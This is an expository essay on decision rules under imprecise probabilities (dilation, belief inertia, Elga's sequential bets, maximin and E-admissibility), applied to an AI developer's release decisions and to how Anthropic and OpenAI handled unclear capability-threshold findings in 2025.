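These effects come from caution and not from imprecision alone. Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, let the worker give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Suppose wages are spread evenly between 0 and 100, there is no unemployment pay, and the worker values next period's money at 90% of today's. By their formula, a worker who fully trusts this distribution accepts any offer of at least 62.7. If she gives the distribution only 90% weight and the worst case the other 10%, her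 minimum falls to 61.1. If she instead splits that 10% between the best case (30% of it) and the worst case (70%), her minimum rises to 63.6.

The reservation wage falls only if the weight on the best case is below about 19%. This limit is lower for more patient workers and approaches zero as they become perfectly patient, so even slight optimism can reverse the standard result.

Levi's tests give the same choices as maximin in the two numerical examples, the factory and the project. In both examples, acting and waiting are each best under some probability in the set, so the choice depends on security. A firm following Levi's tests delays the factory, and an investor following them takes the certain 5.

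### When evidence widens the range

In all these models, people know how to interpret the evidence. A developer may not know how reliable its test is, in which case the result can widen the developer's range of probabilities.

Suppose the developer knows that p is exactly 0.5, perhaps because half of all models trained in this way have been dangerous. It has a test that is right with probability a, whether or not D holds, but it knows only that a is between 0.2 and 0.9. If the test reports danger, Bayes' rule gives

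0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5(1 − a)) = a,

so the probability of D is now anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. If the test reports safety, the probability of D is 1 − a, which is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The developer started with a single number and has a wide range after either result. This widening, whatever the evidence turns out to be, is what decision theorists call dilation.

Before the test, waiting was clearly best, with an expected utility of 2.5. After either result, the range includes 0.4, so neither releasing now nor waiting is clearly better.

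The philosopher Roger White made dilation prominent with a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who knows whether a statement X is true writes X on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on heads. You know nothing about X, and they paint over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They toss it, and it lands with X facing up. The coin has landed heads exactly if X is true, so your probability for heads should now equal your probability for X. If that could be anything from 0 to 1, your probability for heads has widened from one half to that whole range. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

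White finds this absurd because seeing X seems to tell you nothing about how a fair coin landed. He also argues that if you know your opinion will be completely open after either result, you should already have that opinion now. This second argument relies on the reflection principle, under which your present probabilities should match the ones you expect to have in the future.

The encyclopedia answers both points well. Seeing X is irrelevant to the toss only if the probability of X is exactly one half, and at any other probability it is evidence one way or the other. Each probability function in the set obeys the reflection principle. In the developer's case, the function with a = 0.9 moves from 0.5 to 0.9 if the test reports danger and to 0.1 if it reports safety, which average 0.5. The function with a = 0.2 moves in the opposite direction, to 0.2 if the test reports danger and to 0.8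 if it reports safety. A group of people who agreed about p but disagreed about the test would also come to disagree about p after seeing the result, without any of them making a mistake.

These replies show that dilation is coherent, but it is still inconvenient. The encyclopedia also mentions attempts to explain why it seems so strange. Hart and Titelbaum point out that learning "heads if and only if X" gives counterintuitive results even with precise probabilities, while Gong and Meng attribute the strangeness to badly specified statistical models.

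A wider range doesn't have to make the choice harder. Suppose the test is right with probability a, which is between 0.65 and 0.9. A report of danger then puts p between 0.65 and 0.9, and a report of safety puts it between 0.1 and 0.35. Both ranges are wider than the single number 0.5, but the first is entirely above 0.4 and the second entirely below it, so the developer waits after a report of danger and releases after a report of safety. The expected utility of this plan is 12.5a − 5, which is at least 3.125, compared with 2.5 for waiting without a test. A developer should therefore judge a test by whether its possible results would settle the choice, rather than by how much it narrows the range.

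### Refusing free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who has precise probabilities and will use the evidence to maximise expected utility, since they could always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Levi and Seidenfeld later sent Good an example of dilation, which undermines this result for people whose beliefs are represented by sets of probabilities.

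Seidenfeld uses dilation in this way to criticise maximin expected utility. His objection applies to the test with a reliability between 0.2 and 0.9. Before the test, a developer that follows maximin waits, because the lowest expected utility of waiting is 2.5. This falls to 1 if the test reports danger and to 0.5 if it reports safety. The restricted release is worth 1.5 after either result, so the developer will switch to it. A developer that foresees this will reject the test even if it is free, and would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid seeing the result.

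The loss arises because the developer chooses again after seeing the test result. A developer that could commit in advance to waiting would still expect 2.5 and have no reason to avoid the test. But a safety team can hardly commit to ignoring the result of a test it has just run.

Levi's rule avoids the problem here, because the restricted release isn't E-admissible and waiting is more secure than full release after either result. But suppose a regulator has banned full release. Before the test, waiting is better than the restricted release. After either result, both are E-admissible and the restricted release is more secure, so free information also moves a developer who follows Levi's rule from 2.5 to 1.5. Levi therefore can't use this objection against maximin without accepting that it sometimes applies to his own rule.

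A developer with precise probabilities doesn't have this difficulty, which is a real advantage. According to the encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele think Good's result can be partly saved for sets of probabilities. And a developer that avoids the difficulty by inventing a figure for a test's reliability may be wrong about what the test's result means.

### Starting from complete ignorance

A developer that begins with every probability of D from 0 to 1 can't learn from its tests at all, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose it runs a test that it knows to be 90% reliable. If its prior probability is q and the test reports danger, the new probability is

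0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)).

A prior of 0.1 becomes 0.5, and a prior of 0.6 becomes about 0.93. But a prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1, so the updated values still fill the whole interval, a result philosophers call belief inertia.

With the developer's usual range of 0.1 to 0.6, the same test works well. A report of danger raises the range to 0.5–0.93, so the developer waits, while a report of safety lowers it to about 0.01–0.14, so the developer releases.

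Walley accepted that a completely open prior leads to inertia, and he thought such a prior had little practical use. He pointed out that a nearly open prior can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Suppose the developer starts with a range from 0.001 to 0.999 for the probability of D. Each independent report of danger multiplies the odds of D by 9, so after three in a row the lowest probability is about 0.42, and the developer should wait. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a completely open prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

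Another repair is to discard any prior that made the evidence look extremely unlikely and update the rest as usual. With the 90% reliable test, a report of danger has a probability of 0.9 under a prior of 1, and 0.1 under a prior of 0. If the developer discards every prior that gave the report less than a fifth of the highest probability, it drops all priors below 0.1. The updated range then runs from 0.5 to 1, and the developer waits. This rule lets the developer learn from the evidence, but the developer has to choose the cut-off, and a cut-off of a tenth would discard nothing. According to the encyclopedia, this approach still needs more work.

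Walley's answer is probably enough for a developer. A developer seldom has a good reason to include a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for D, and if it includes neither, a long enough run of good, independent tests will settle the choice.

### A betting contest

A wide set of probabilities can respond slowly to evidence, and inertia is an extreme, less common case of this problem. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe simulations that measure how much this slowness hurts performance. Computer players bet on a coin of unknown bias in runs of 1,000 games, seeing four new tosses before each bet. In each game, the program picks a random number δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining yields 0.

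One player, "Stan", started with a single prior that treated every bias as equally likely, and maximised expected winnings. The others used a set of priors, some favouring heads and some tails, with nine decision rules. The researchers tried coins with a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of heads.

Stan made significantly higher average profits than the imprecise players. When the coin was strongly biased, Stan consistently beat them all. With other coins, some matched Stan, but none did better. Stan was also better at avoiding overall losses, although people often recommend imprecise probabilities as the cautious choice.

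For example, after four heads in four tosses, Stan's probability for heads is 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose an imprecise player's priors range from the equivalent of having seen one head and nine tails to the equivalent of having seen nine heads and one tail. After the same four tosses, its probability for heads ranges from 5/14 to 13/14, or about 0.36 to 0.93. If δ is 0.6, Stan bets on heads, while a cautious imprecise player abstains. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the imprecise player's range has narrowed to between 0.83 and 0.90 and it bets on heads too, but by then Stan has had many more chances to win.

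Radzvilas and colleagues call this conflict the ambiguity dilemma. The imprecise players could do better with a narrower set of priors, but that set would less accurately represent how little they know at the start.

The result counts against using very wide sets where feedback is fast and frequent, as when a developer runs thousands of automated checks and soon learns which were right. A release decision is much less like the game, because each new model may be dangerous in a new way, whereas the coin's bias stays the same from toss to toss. A developer may also make only a few such decisions. And although early wins protected Stan from later losses in the simulations, a bad release can do more harm than earlier profits can offset.

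### Models of AI adoption

Some recent models apply option value to AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. The firm's surplus in each period is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the available AI. If it deploys now, it earns a surplus at once, but its system benefits from only part of later progress. If it waits or runs a pilot, it sees how much AI improves before deciding whether to deploy. The pilot costs money and earns nothing directly, but it makes the firm more skilled.

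In Tewari's example, current AI quality is 1, the firm's skill is 0.8, and deployment costs 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises skill to 1.2. The value of each of the three choices depends on how good the firm expects AI to become and how much of that improvement its system would capture.

| Expected future quality | Share of progress captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20% | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
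| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive compared with the alternatives. At an expected quality of 1.8, the firm should deploy if its system would capture at least 48% of the improvement, but at 2.4 the threshold rises to 73%. More uncertainty about progress, with the same average, raises the value of waiting and of the pilot but not of immediate deployment, because only waiting and the pilot let the firm decline if progress disappoints. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skill it creates is worth more than the pilot costs.

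Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, describes the figures as illustrations, not estimates. The model also assumes a known probability distribution for future progress, so it covers risk but not imprecision.

Imprecision can change the recommendation. Suppose the system would capture 20% of progress and the firm thinks expected future quality could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4. Piloting and waiting are both E-admissible, and deploying is never best. The lowest expected value is −0.103 for the pilot and 0 for waiting, so under Levi's tests the firm waits. It avoids an expected loss of up to about 0.1 but may give up a gain of almost 0.6. Cautious tie-breaking can therefore stop a firm from accepting even a small expected loss in order to learn.

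### Regulating a developer that knows more

A regulator has a further difficulty, because the developer usually learns about a technology first and may not share what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The developer can find out which only by developing it, and development is irreversible. For any given belief about the technology, the developer wants at least as much development as the regulator does. The regulator knows both sides' payoffs and the initial probability of harm, but not what the developer will learn or when. It wants the rule with the highest worst-case payoff across every way the developer might learn.

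Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax combined with a hard cap on development achieves this. The tax doesn't rise with the amount of development, so it doesn't affect when a participating developer stops. If the developer gets bad news and stops before reaching the cap, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. The cap matters when the developer is just optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

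An example with invented payoffs shows how the cap is set. Suppose that developing a beneficial technology to level l is worth 8l − l² to both the developer and the public, while a harmful one costs the developer 2l + l² and the public 6l + l². If the initial probability of harm is 0.4 and nobody learns more, the developer would choose level 2, and a regulator that ignored tax revenue would choose 1.2. The best rule maximises the sum of the developer's and the public's expected payoffs, 6.4l − 2l², which gives a cap of 1.6. The tax takes the developer's whole expected gain at that level, which is 3.84. If the regulator gave less weight to revenue, the cap would be closer to 1.2.

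Without a cap, the regulator does worst if the developer learns only through bad news. Each step without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to take the next one. The regulator's expected losses can then grow without limit, even with some taxes that rise steadily with development. This is a strong argument for a cap on technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because a long period without an accident is weak evidence that they are safe. A tax that rises steeply enough can give similar protection.

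If the regulator also learns, the best cap changes with the regulator's beliefs, not with any extra information the developer may have. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products within limits that the authorities adjust. Expertise is valuable to the regulator because better evidence lets it raise the cap for safe technologies and lower it for dangerous ones.

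The rule protects against ignorance about how the developer learns, but it still requires a single initial probability of harm. In the invented example, the cap is 4 − 6p, where p is that probability. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the cap could range from 3.4 down to 0.4, and the regulator would need another rule to choose a figure.

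## When each cautious step is reasonable and the sequence is not

A developer may wait out of caution even when no new evidence will arrive before the next review. A developer with a range of probabilities can hold back at every review, for a good reason each time, and still end up worse off, whatever the facts turn out to be, than if it had released every time. The philosopher Adam Elga uses sequences like this to argue that nobody should have imprecise probabilities.

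### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, grants that imprecise probabilities look natural at first. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right, and a range such as 10% to 80% looks more reasonable.

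Suppose a person has that range for a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers her bet A and then, as soon as she has accepted or declined it, bet B. She knows from the start that she will be offered both and that her opinion about H won't change in between.

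If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 for certain, and if she declines both, she gains nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one. Anyone with a precise probability does so, because A is worth taking if H is less than 60% likely, B is worth taking if H is more than 40% likely, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. A range from 10% to 80% includes some probabilities that favour declining A and others that favour declining B, so a person with that range may decline both if she judges each bet separately by E-admissibility.

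Elga concludes that rational people have precise probabilities. He doesn't claim that the evidence always determines a single correct probability, so two people with the same evidence might rationally adopt 30% and 70%. He admits that he has no further argument for his main premise and can only ask readers to imagine someone declining both bets.

A defender of ranges can avoid the problem by betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it would be strange if the same evidence fixed an exact price of $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true.

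### The same problem with release dates

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can offer a model in the first half of the year, the second half, both or neither. A criminal group will try to misuse the model in exactly one half, and the probability q that it will be the first is between 0.2 and 0.8. The developer will learn nothing about the group's timing until the year is over. Offering the model in a given half loses 10 if the group's attempt falls in that half and gains 15 otherwise, while not offering it is worth 0.

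Releasing in the first period has an expected utility of 15 − 25q, and releasing in the second has 25q − 10. Each ranges from −5 to 10. A developer that considers the first period alone finds that releasing and holding back are both E-admissible, compares their lowest expected utilities, and holds back. Six months later it reasons the same way and holds back again. It ends the year with a utility of 0, although releasing both times would have guaranteed 15 − 10 = 5.

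Each refusal has some support in the forecasts. Refusing in the first period has the higher expected utility if q is above 0.6, and refusing in the second does if q is below 0.4, so no value of q supports both.

The example assumes that gains in one period can make up for losses in the other. That is easy to accept when only money is involved, as in Elga's bets. But a developer that releases twice ensures that its model is available when the criminals try to use it. If the loss of 10 stands for deaths, someone who thinks commercial benefits can't compensate for deaths would refuse to add the gains and losses together, and would have no reason to regret holding back twice.

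### Treating the choices as one plan

Peter Walley had worried about a similar case, in which a cautious person turns down two opposed bets that together guarantee a profit. Levi replied in 1999 that someone who expects to face both choices should consider them together. The developer would then compare four plans.

| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release twice | 5 | 5 | q is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
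| Release in the first period only | 15 − 25q | −5 | q is 0.4 or less |
| Release in the second period only | 25q − 10 | −5 | q is 0.6 or more |
| Hold back twice | 0 | 0 | Never |

Holding back twice isn't E-admissible, because releasing twice is better by 5 at every q. Of the other three plans, releasing twice has the highest security level, whether the developer measures security by lowest expected utility or by worst payoff. So if the developer applies Levi's tests to whole plans, being cautious means releasing both times.

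Elga counts Levi among those who accept declining both bets, citing a 1985 passage in which Levi says that a person needn't use the same probability in two decision problems. But that passage is about "distinct hypothetical contexts", in which the person faces one problem or the other. Levi also discussed a person who knows that she will face both.

Levi's reply works if the developer can commit to both decisions at the start. If it can't, its only options in the first period are to release or hold back. A plan for the second period is then only a prediction about what the developer will do, so Levi can't simply treat all four plans as options.

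In this example, the plan to release twice doesn't need a binding commitment, provided that the developer counts what it has already risked. After the first release, a second release guarantees a total of 5, while holding back leaves a total between −5 and 10. A developer following the security rule therefore releases again. If it looks only at the second period's payoffs, it compares a worst case of −5 from releasing with 0 from holding back, and so holds back. It then still bears the risk from the first period, with no chance of an offsetting gain in the second.

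The first release adds the same pending payoff to both of the developer's remaining options. Steele objected that a shared payoff can change which option a security test selects, but here that effect helps the developer, because the shared payoff makes the second release safe.

### When the second choice is uncertain or belongs to someone else

Suppose the developer doesn't expect a second opportunity. It holds back in the first period, a second opportunity arises anyway, and it holds back again. Levi thinks this is nothing to worry about. He seems right if it happens once, because the developer never had the chance to choose the pair of releases. But a developer that has been surprised this way several times should start to expect further opportunities.

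If the developer is unsure whether it will get a second opportunity, Levi says that it can include this uncertainty in its calculations. Let s be the chance that the opportunity arises, and suppose this has nothing to do with when the danger falls. Releasing now, and again if possible, is then worth

15 − 25q + s(25q − 10),

which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it equals 10s − 5. Holding back now and releasing later if possible is worth s(25q − 10), with a minimum of −5s. Never releasing is worth 0, but for any s above 0 it still isn't best under any q.

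| Chance of a second opportunity | Levi's tests applied to whole plans | Levi's tests applied at each step, with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Hold back now, release later if possible | Hold back each time |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Release each time | Hold back each time |
| Above 1/2 | Release each time | Release each time |

When s is below one third, the developer can't rely on its own plan to hold back now and release later. At the second choice, releasing has a minimum of −5 and holding back is worth 0, so by the same tests the developer would hold back again. To carry out the plan, it would have to commit itself in advance. A developer that used maximin expected utility would have no such conflict here, because whenever s is below one half it would plan never to release and would follow that plan. The conflict arises because Levi's first test removes "never release" from the list of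 plans but doesn't remove holding back from the second choice.

The same arithmetic applies if someone else will make the second decision. Suppose a new management team takes over in July. If the first team held back, the new team will too. If the first team released, the new team will also release with probability t. Releasing now then has a minimum of 10t − 5, so a cautious first team should release only if t is above one half. If the new team answers only for results in its own period, it is certain to hold back, and the first team will foresee this and hold back too. They miss the sure 5 because nobody is responsible for the total, and this can happen even if both teams have the same forecasts and the same attitude to caution.

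### Replies that look ahead

Several philosophers have answered Elga by letting the person anticipate her own later choice. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin expected utility in this way. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that this defense works if the person knows her own present opinions and knows that she will choose rationally later, that her opinion of H won't change, and that she will remember what she did.

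Chandler's proof has two cases, which carry over to the release example. If q is certain to be above 0.4, a developer that held back in the first period will release in the second, because that release has positive expected utility throughout the range. If q could be 0.4 or less, a developer that holds back first cannot secure a positive minimum expected utility. If it releases first, it can secure at least 5 by completing the pair with a second release, so it releases first. The developer does not hold back twice in either case.

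In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that maximin escapes his argument if the person looks ahead, and he credits Teddy Seidenfeld with pressing this point on him earlier. He notes that maximin has other drawbacks, including that a person who follows it may pay to avoid relevant information.

Looking ahead doesn't by itself solve the problem for E-admissibility. After either first choice, the rule permits the developer to release or hold back in the second period, so the developer can't predict which it will do. If it thinks the two equally likely whatever it does now, the second period adds the same amount to the value of both present options, so holding back now is still best at q = 0.8, and holding back later is still best at q = 0.2. Chandler shows that maximality and interval dominance have the same problem.

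Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise probabilities can predict their own choices well enough for any of these replies to work. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. You would happily buy it for 1 cent and refuse it at 99 cents. At 45 cents you might buy it on a whim, but if the sale fell through, you might refuse the same offer five minutes later. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of people with imprecise probabilities, so a theory that makes the later bet predictable misdescribes them.

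This is a good objection to maximin as an account of how people behave. It is weaker against an organisation with a written rule, because the rule can make its behaviour more stable than an individual's. The developer also does not need to be certain about its later choice. If it would hold back again after holding back once, it needs only a better than even chance of following the first release with a second. But it may not have that chance if its rule is E-admissibility with no agreed tie-break, or if the board may change the rule before July.

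### Tying the second choice to the first

Elga also considers rules under which the first decision restricts the second. A person might narrow her range of probabilities for H after each choice, so that declining bet A left her with a range of 60% to 80%. She would then accept B, but she would have narrowed her range without learning anything about H. Elga compares this to becoming confident that it will rain because you decided to wear a poncho.

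Alternatively, she might keep her opinions but plan to accept B, and stick to the plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has declined A, then accepting or declining B has the same consequences for her as if nobody had offered her A. Elga sees no reason why she should have to accept B in one case and not the other. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to a rule that condemns the sequence of refusals while allowing each refusal.

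This is hard to answer on Sally's behalf, but a developer often has reasons for keeping to a plan that Sally doesn't have. It may have promised customers a July release, or hired staff to monitor it. A public commitment can also stop each new review from reopening the question. These reasons belong in the payoffs, so the developer can count them without valuing plan-keeping in itself. Mahtani thinks that planning and sequence rules are at least the right kind of answer to her stronger version of the problem, because they rule out the two refusals while allowing unstable behaviour in general.

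### Permitted mistakes and changes of mind

Another reply is to accept that a rational person might decline both bets. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) describes a view he developed with Katie Steele, on which a decision theory shouldn't force anyone into a sure loss but may permit choices that lead to one. E-admissibility meets this standard in Elga's case because it allows the person to accept both bets as well as to decline both.

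The defence doesn't help a developer that adds a security test and looks at each period alone. That developer must hold back both times, so its rule requires the worse sequence. Cautious tie-breaking therefore depends on foresight more than E-admissibility alone does. Even when the rule only permits the worse sequence, a developer that can foresee a sure 5 would want advice on how to get it.

The philosopher Sarah Moss compares choosing with imprecise probabilities to facing a moral dilemma. Someone torn between two obligations may settle on one and later change her mind without being irrational at either time. In Moss's theory, as Bradley presents it, a person "identifies with" one probability function in her set and acts on it. She can later identify with another, but this happens rarely and she can't do it strategically. If she keeps the same function for both of Elga's bets, she will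 accept at least one. If she genuinely changes her mind between them, she could still decline both.

The comparison is more convincing for a person than for a company, where an apparent change of mind between reviews may only mean that different people attended. It still suggests that reviewers could usefully ask, at the second review, whether anyone has reconsidered q or whether the developer is just using whichever estimate favours delay.

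Bradley groups Moss's theory with two others that avoid Elga's problem. Susanna Rinard holds that declining both bets is definitely impermissible, but that it is indeterminate whether declining either one is permissible. Under Rohan Sud's rule, a person avoids any first step that could be part of a sequence of choices that is not best under any probability in her set, so she accepts bet A.

Bradley's objection is that all three rule out the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment when the bets come one after the other. Suppose you bet on two separate draws from Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the balls are red, and the first ball goes back before the second draw. You choose red over black for the first draw, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" for the second. The two bets together have an expected value of exactly one prize. If the urn contains more black balls than red, you would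 have done better to bet on black in the first draw, and if it contains fewer, you would have done better to bet on "red or yellow" in the second. So no probability makes this pair strictly best, and it ties for best only if black is exactly as likely as red. Bradley notes that adding a tiny bonus to the bet on black would break that tie, but wouldn't change the choice of someone who dislikes ambiguity.

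People who think Ellsberg's subjects are reasonable therefore have reason to distrust rules that require one probability for a whole sequence. But Bradley acknowledges that the urn case differs from Elga's. Elga's two bets depend on the same event, and declining both is worse than accepting both whatever happens. The urn bets depend on different draws, and the cautious pair can win both prizes. A developer can consistently condemn declining both of Elga's bets and still allow the cautious pair of urn bets.

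### Whole plans and single steps

Decision theorists distinguish between the normal form of a problem, in which the chooser picks a complete plan at the start, and the extensive form, in which she makes each decision when she reaches it. The two forms lead to the same choices if she maximizes expected utility with a single probability function, but they can lead to different choices under other rules.

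| Rule in the two-period example | Choosing a whole plan | Judging each period alone | Looking ahead, with pending payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with q = 0.5 | Release twice | Release twice | Release twice |
| E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance alone | Anything except holding back twice | Anything | Anything |
| Maximin expected utility | Release twice | Hold back twice | Release twice |
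| Levi's tests, with security as lowest expected utility | Release twice | Hold back twice | Release twice |
| Minimax regret | Release twice | Release twice | Release twice |

Minimax regret avoids the problem here because it selects release in each period, when releasing could fall short of the better choice by at most 5 and holding back could fall short by 10. With other payoffs, the rule could also select holding back.

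Huntley and Troffaes (2009) prove in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* that a rule can guarantee agreement between plans and later choices only if it ranks all options from best to worst, allowing ties. Many rules for imprecise probabilities don't rank options this way. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) illustrates this kind of agreement with a person who plans to turn down scones and then choose ice cream over cake. Her plan and her later choice agree if she would also choose ice cream over cake when nobody had mentioned scones.

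E-admissibility fails this requirement in the release example. After the developer has held back once, holding back again is acceptable when the second choice is judged on its own, but no acceptable plan includes holding back twice. The 2011 paper also shows that working backwards from the last choice can identify the right plans without a complete ranking. The developer drops later choices that are unacceptable on their own, keeps all the others, and then compares the complete plans that remain. In this example, it drops nothing at the second step and removes "hold back twice" when it compares the complete plans.

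A complete ranking isn't enough to guarantee that individual choices agree with the best sequence, because maximin ranks every option and still has difficulties with sequences. It violates expected utility theory's independence principle, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened to allow for hedging. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argues that it is better to give up the complete ranking than independence, because giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices.

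Suppose a developer that follows maximin can either hold back for the whole year or let a fair coin determine its release date. Heads means a release in the first period only. If tails means the same, the coin toss has a minimum expected utility of −5, and the developer refuses it. If tails means a release in the second period only, the coin toss has an expected utility of 2.5 at every q, and the developer accepts it. Yet if the coin had already landed tails, the developer would rank the two releases equally. Replacing one option with another that the developer considers equally good has therefore reversed its first decision.

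Levi's theory treats the two releases as incomparable, so he needn't accept that replacing one with the other makes no difference. He thinks the objection applies to Gärdenfors and Sahlin because they use security to rank all options. But without such a ranking, people may later choose differently from how they planned. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises an influential argument by the economist Peter Hammond, who derived the axioms of expected utility from consistency across sequences. It then offers a related argument based on sure losses, while noting that some people deny that these losses matter. Someone who won't accept either problem is left with a single probability, as Elga wants.

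### Reviewing a release every few months

The missed gain can grow with the number of reviews. Suppose the developer reviews its decision every quarter, and the danger will fall in exactly one of the four quarters. For each quarter, the forecasts allow a probability of danger as high as 0.8. Each release, judged alone, still has a minimum expected value of −5, so a cautious developer holds back all four times. Releasing in every quarter would have guaranteed a total of 3 × 15 − 10 = 35.

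But repeated caution isn't always a mistake of this kind. The sure gain exists because danger in one period means safety in the others. In the running example, a model in state D this quarter will stay there next quarter unless the developer fixes it, so a later release can't offset the risk of an earlier one. Waiting at both reviews may be best if p is high, in which case the plan is E-admissible.

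A developer can test for the problem by asking whether any one probability function in its set would support all its past decisions and the next one. If it held back in January because q might be 0.7 and wants to hold back in July because q might be 0.3, with no new evidence since January, no single function would support both decisions. If evidence has arrived, the developer should compare plans that specify how it would respond to each result.

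It can also write down the plan before the first review and make one body responsible for the combined outcome. In the two-period example, that body should approve both releases together. In July, it should count the January release, whose result is still unknown, as part of what is at stake.

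## How deployment frameworks handle unclear capability findings

Several AI developers have written release policies that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. Tests often can't show whether a model has reached a threshold, so a developer needs a default for unclear results. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added the stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold. This default looks like Levi's cautious tie-breaking, but it can restrict a release even when every forecast favours going ahead.

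### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needs these protections if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this.

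The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one of the main tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The online primer *Claude 4* gives average scores of 25% for the first group and 63% for the group using Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4 therefore multiplied the score by about 2.53, which was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk.

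The result was below the limit, but the gap was small compared with the margin of error. If the first group's true score was 22%, the multiplier would already be 2.86. If both scores were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the multiplier could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had a multiplier of 1.70, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. But if Anthropic compared both models with the same control group, a true control score of 15% would put Sonnet 4 above 2.8 too. So if Anthropic had to allow for every error within the margins, the trial alone would not justify treating the two models differently. Anthropic also had evidence that Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. A developer that promises to act unless it can rule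 out a capability still has to decide how unlikely an error must be before it can ignore that error.

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, used the Opus 4 decision to ask whether such tests measure the risk of amateurs making bioweapons. A written plan is only a proxy for the ability to make one, so some uncertainty would remain no matter how many people took the tests.

Anthropic applied its policy's default, which requires the stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic was not certain that Opus 4 posed severe bioweapon risks but had not ruled it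 out. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it might return to the weaker protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic also had a reason that did not depend on the test results. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to put the new protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary by then, so that it would have them ready and could start improving them through use. It would therefore probably have made the same decision with somewhat lower scores.

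### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A few weeks later, OpenAI treated its model gpt-5-thinking the same way, again without definitive evidence.

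ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High, so the scores alone don't explain the change. OpenAI may have thought the agent's tools made it more dangerous than its scores suggested, or it may have become more cautious about the same scores. In terms of the running example, either the top of OpenAI's range for p rose or its threshold fell, and an outsider would need to know both figures to tell which.

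Fortune (2025) reported that this was OpenAI's first product with a High classification for biological risk. OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out that the model could meaningfully help novices, but Fortune reported that the classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to them. This misreading is easy to make because a company uses the same label whether it thinks the danger is 20% or 95% likely.

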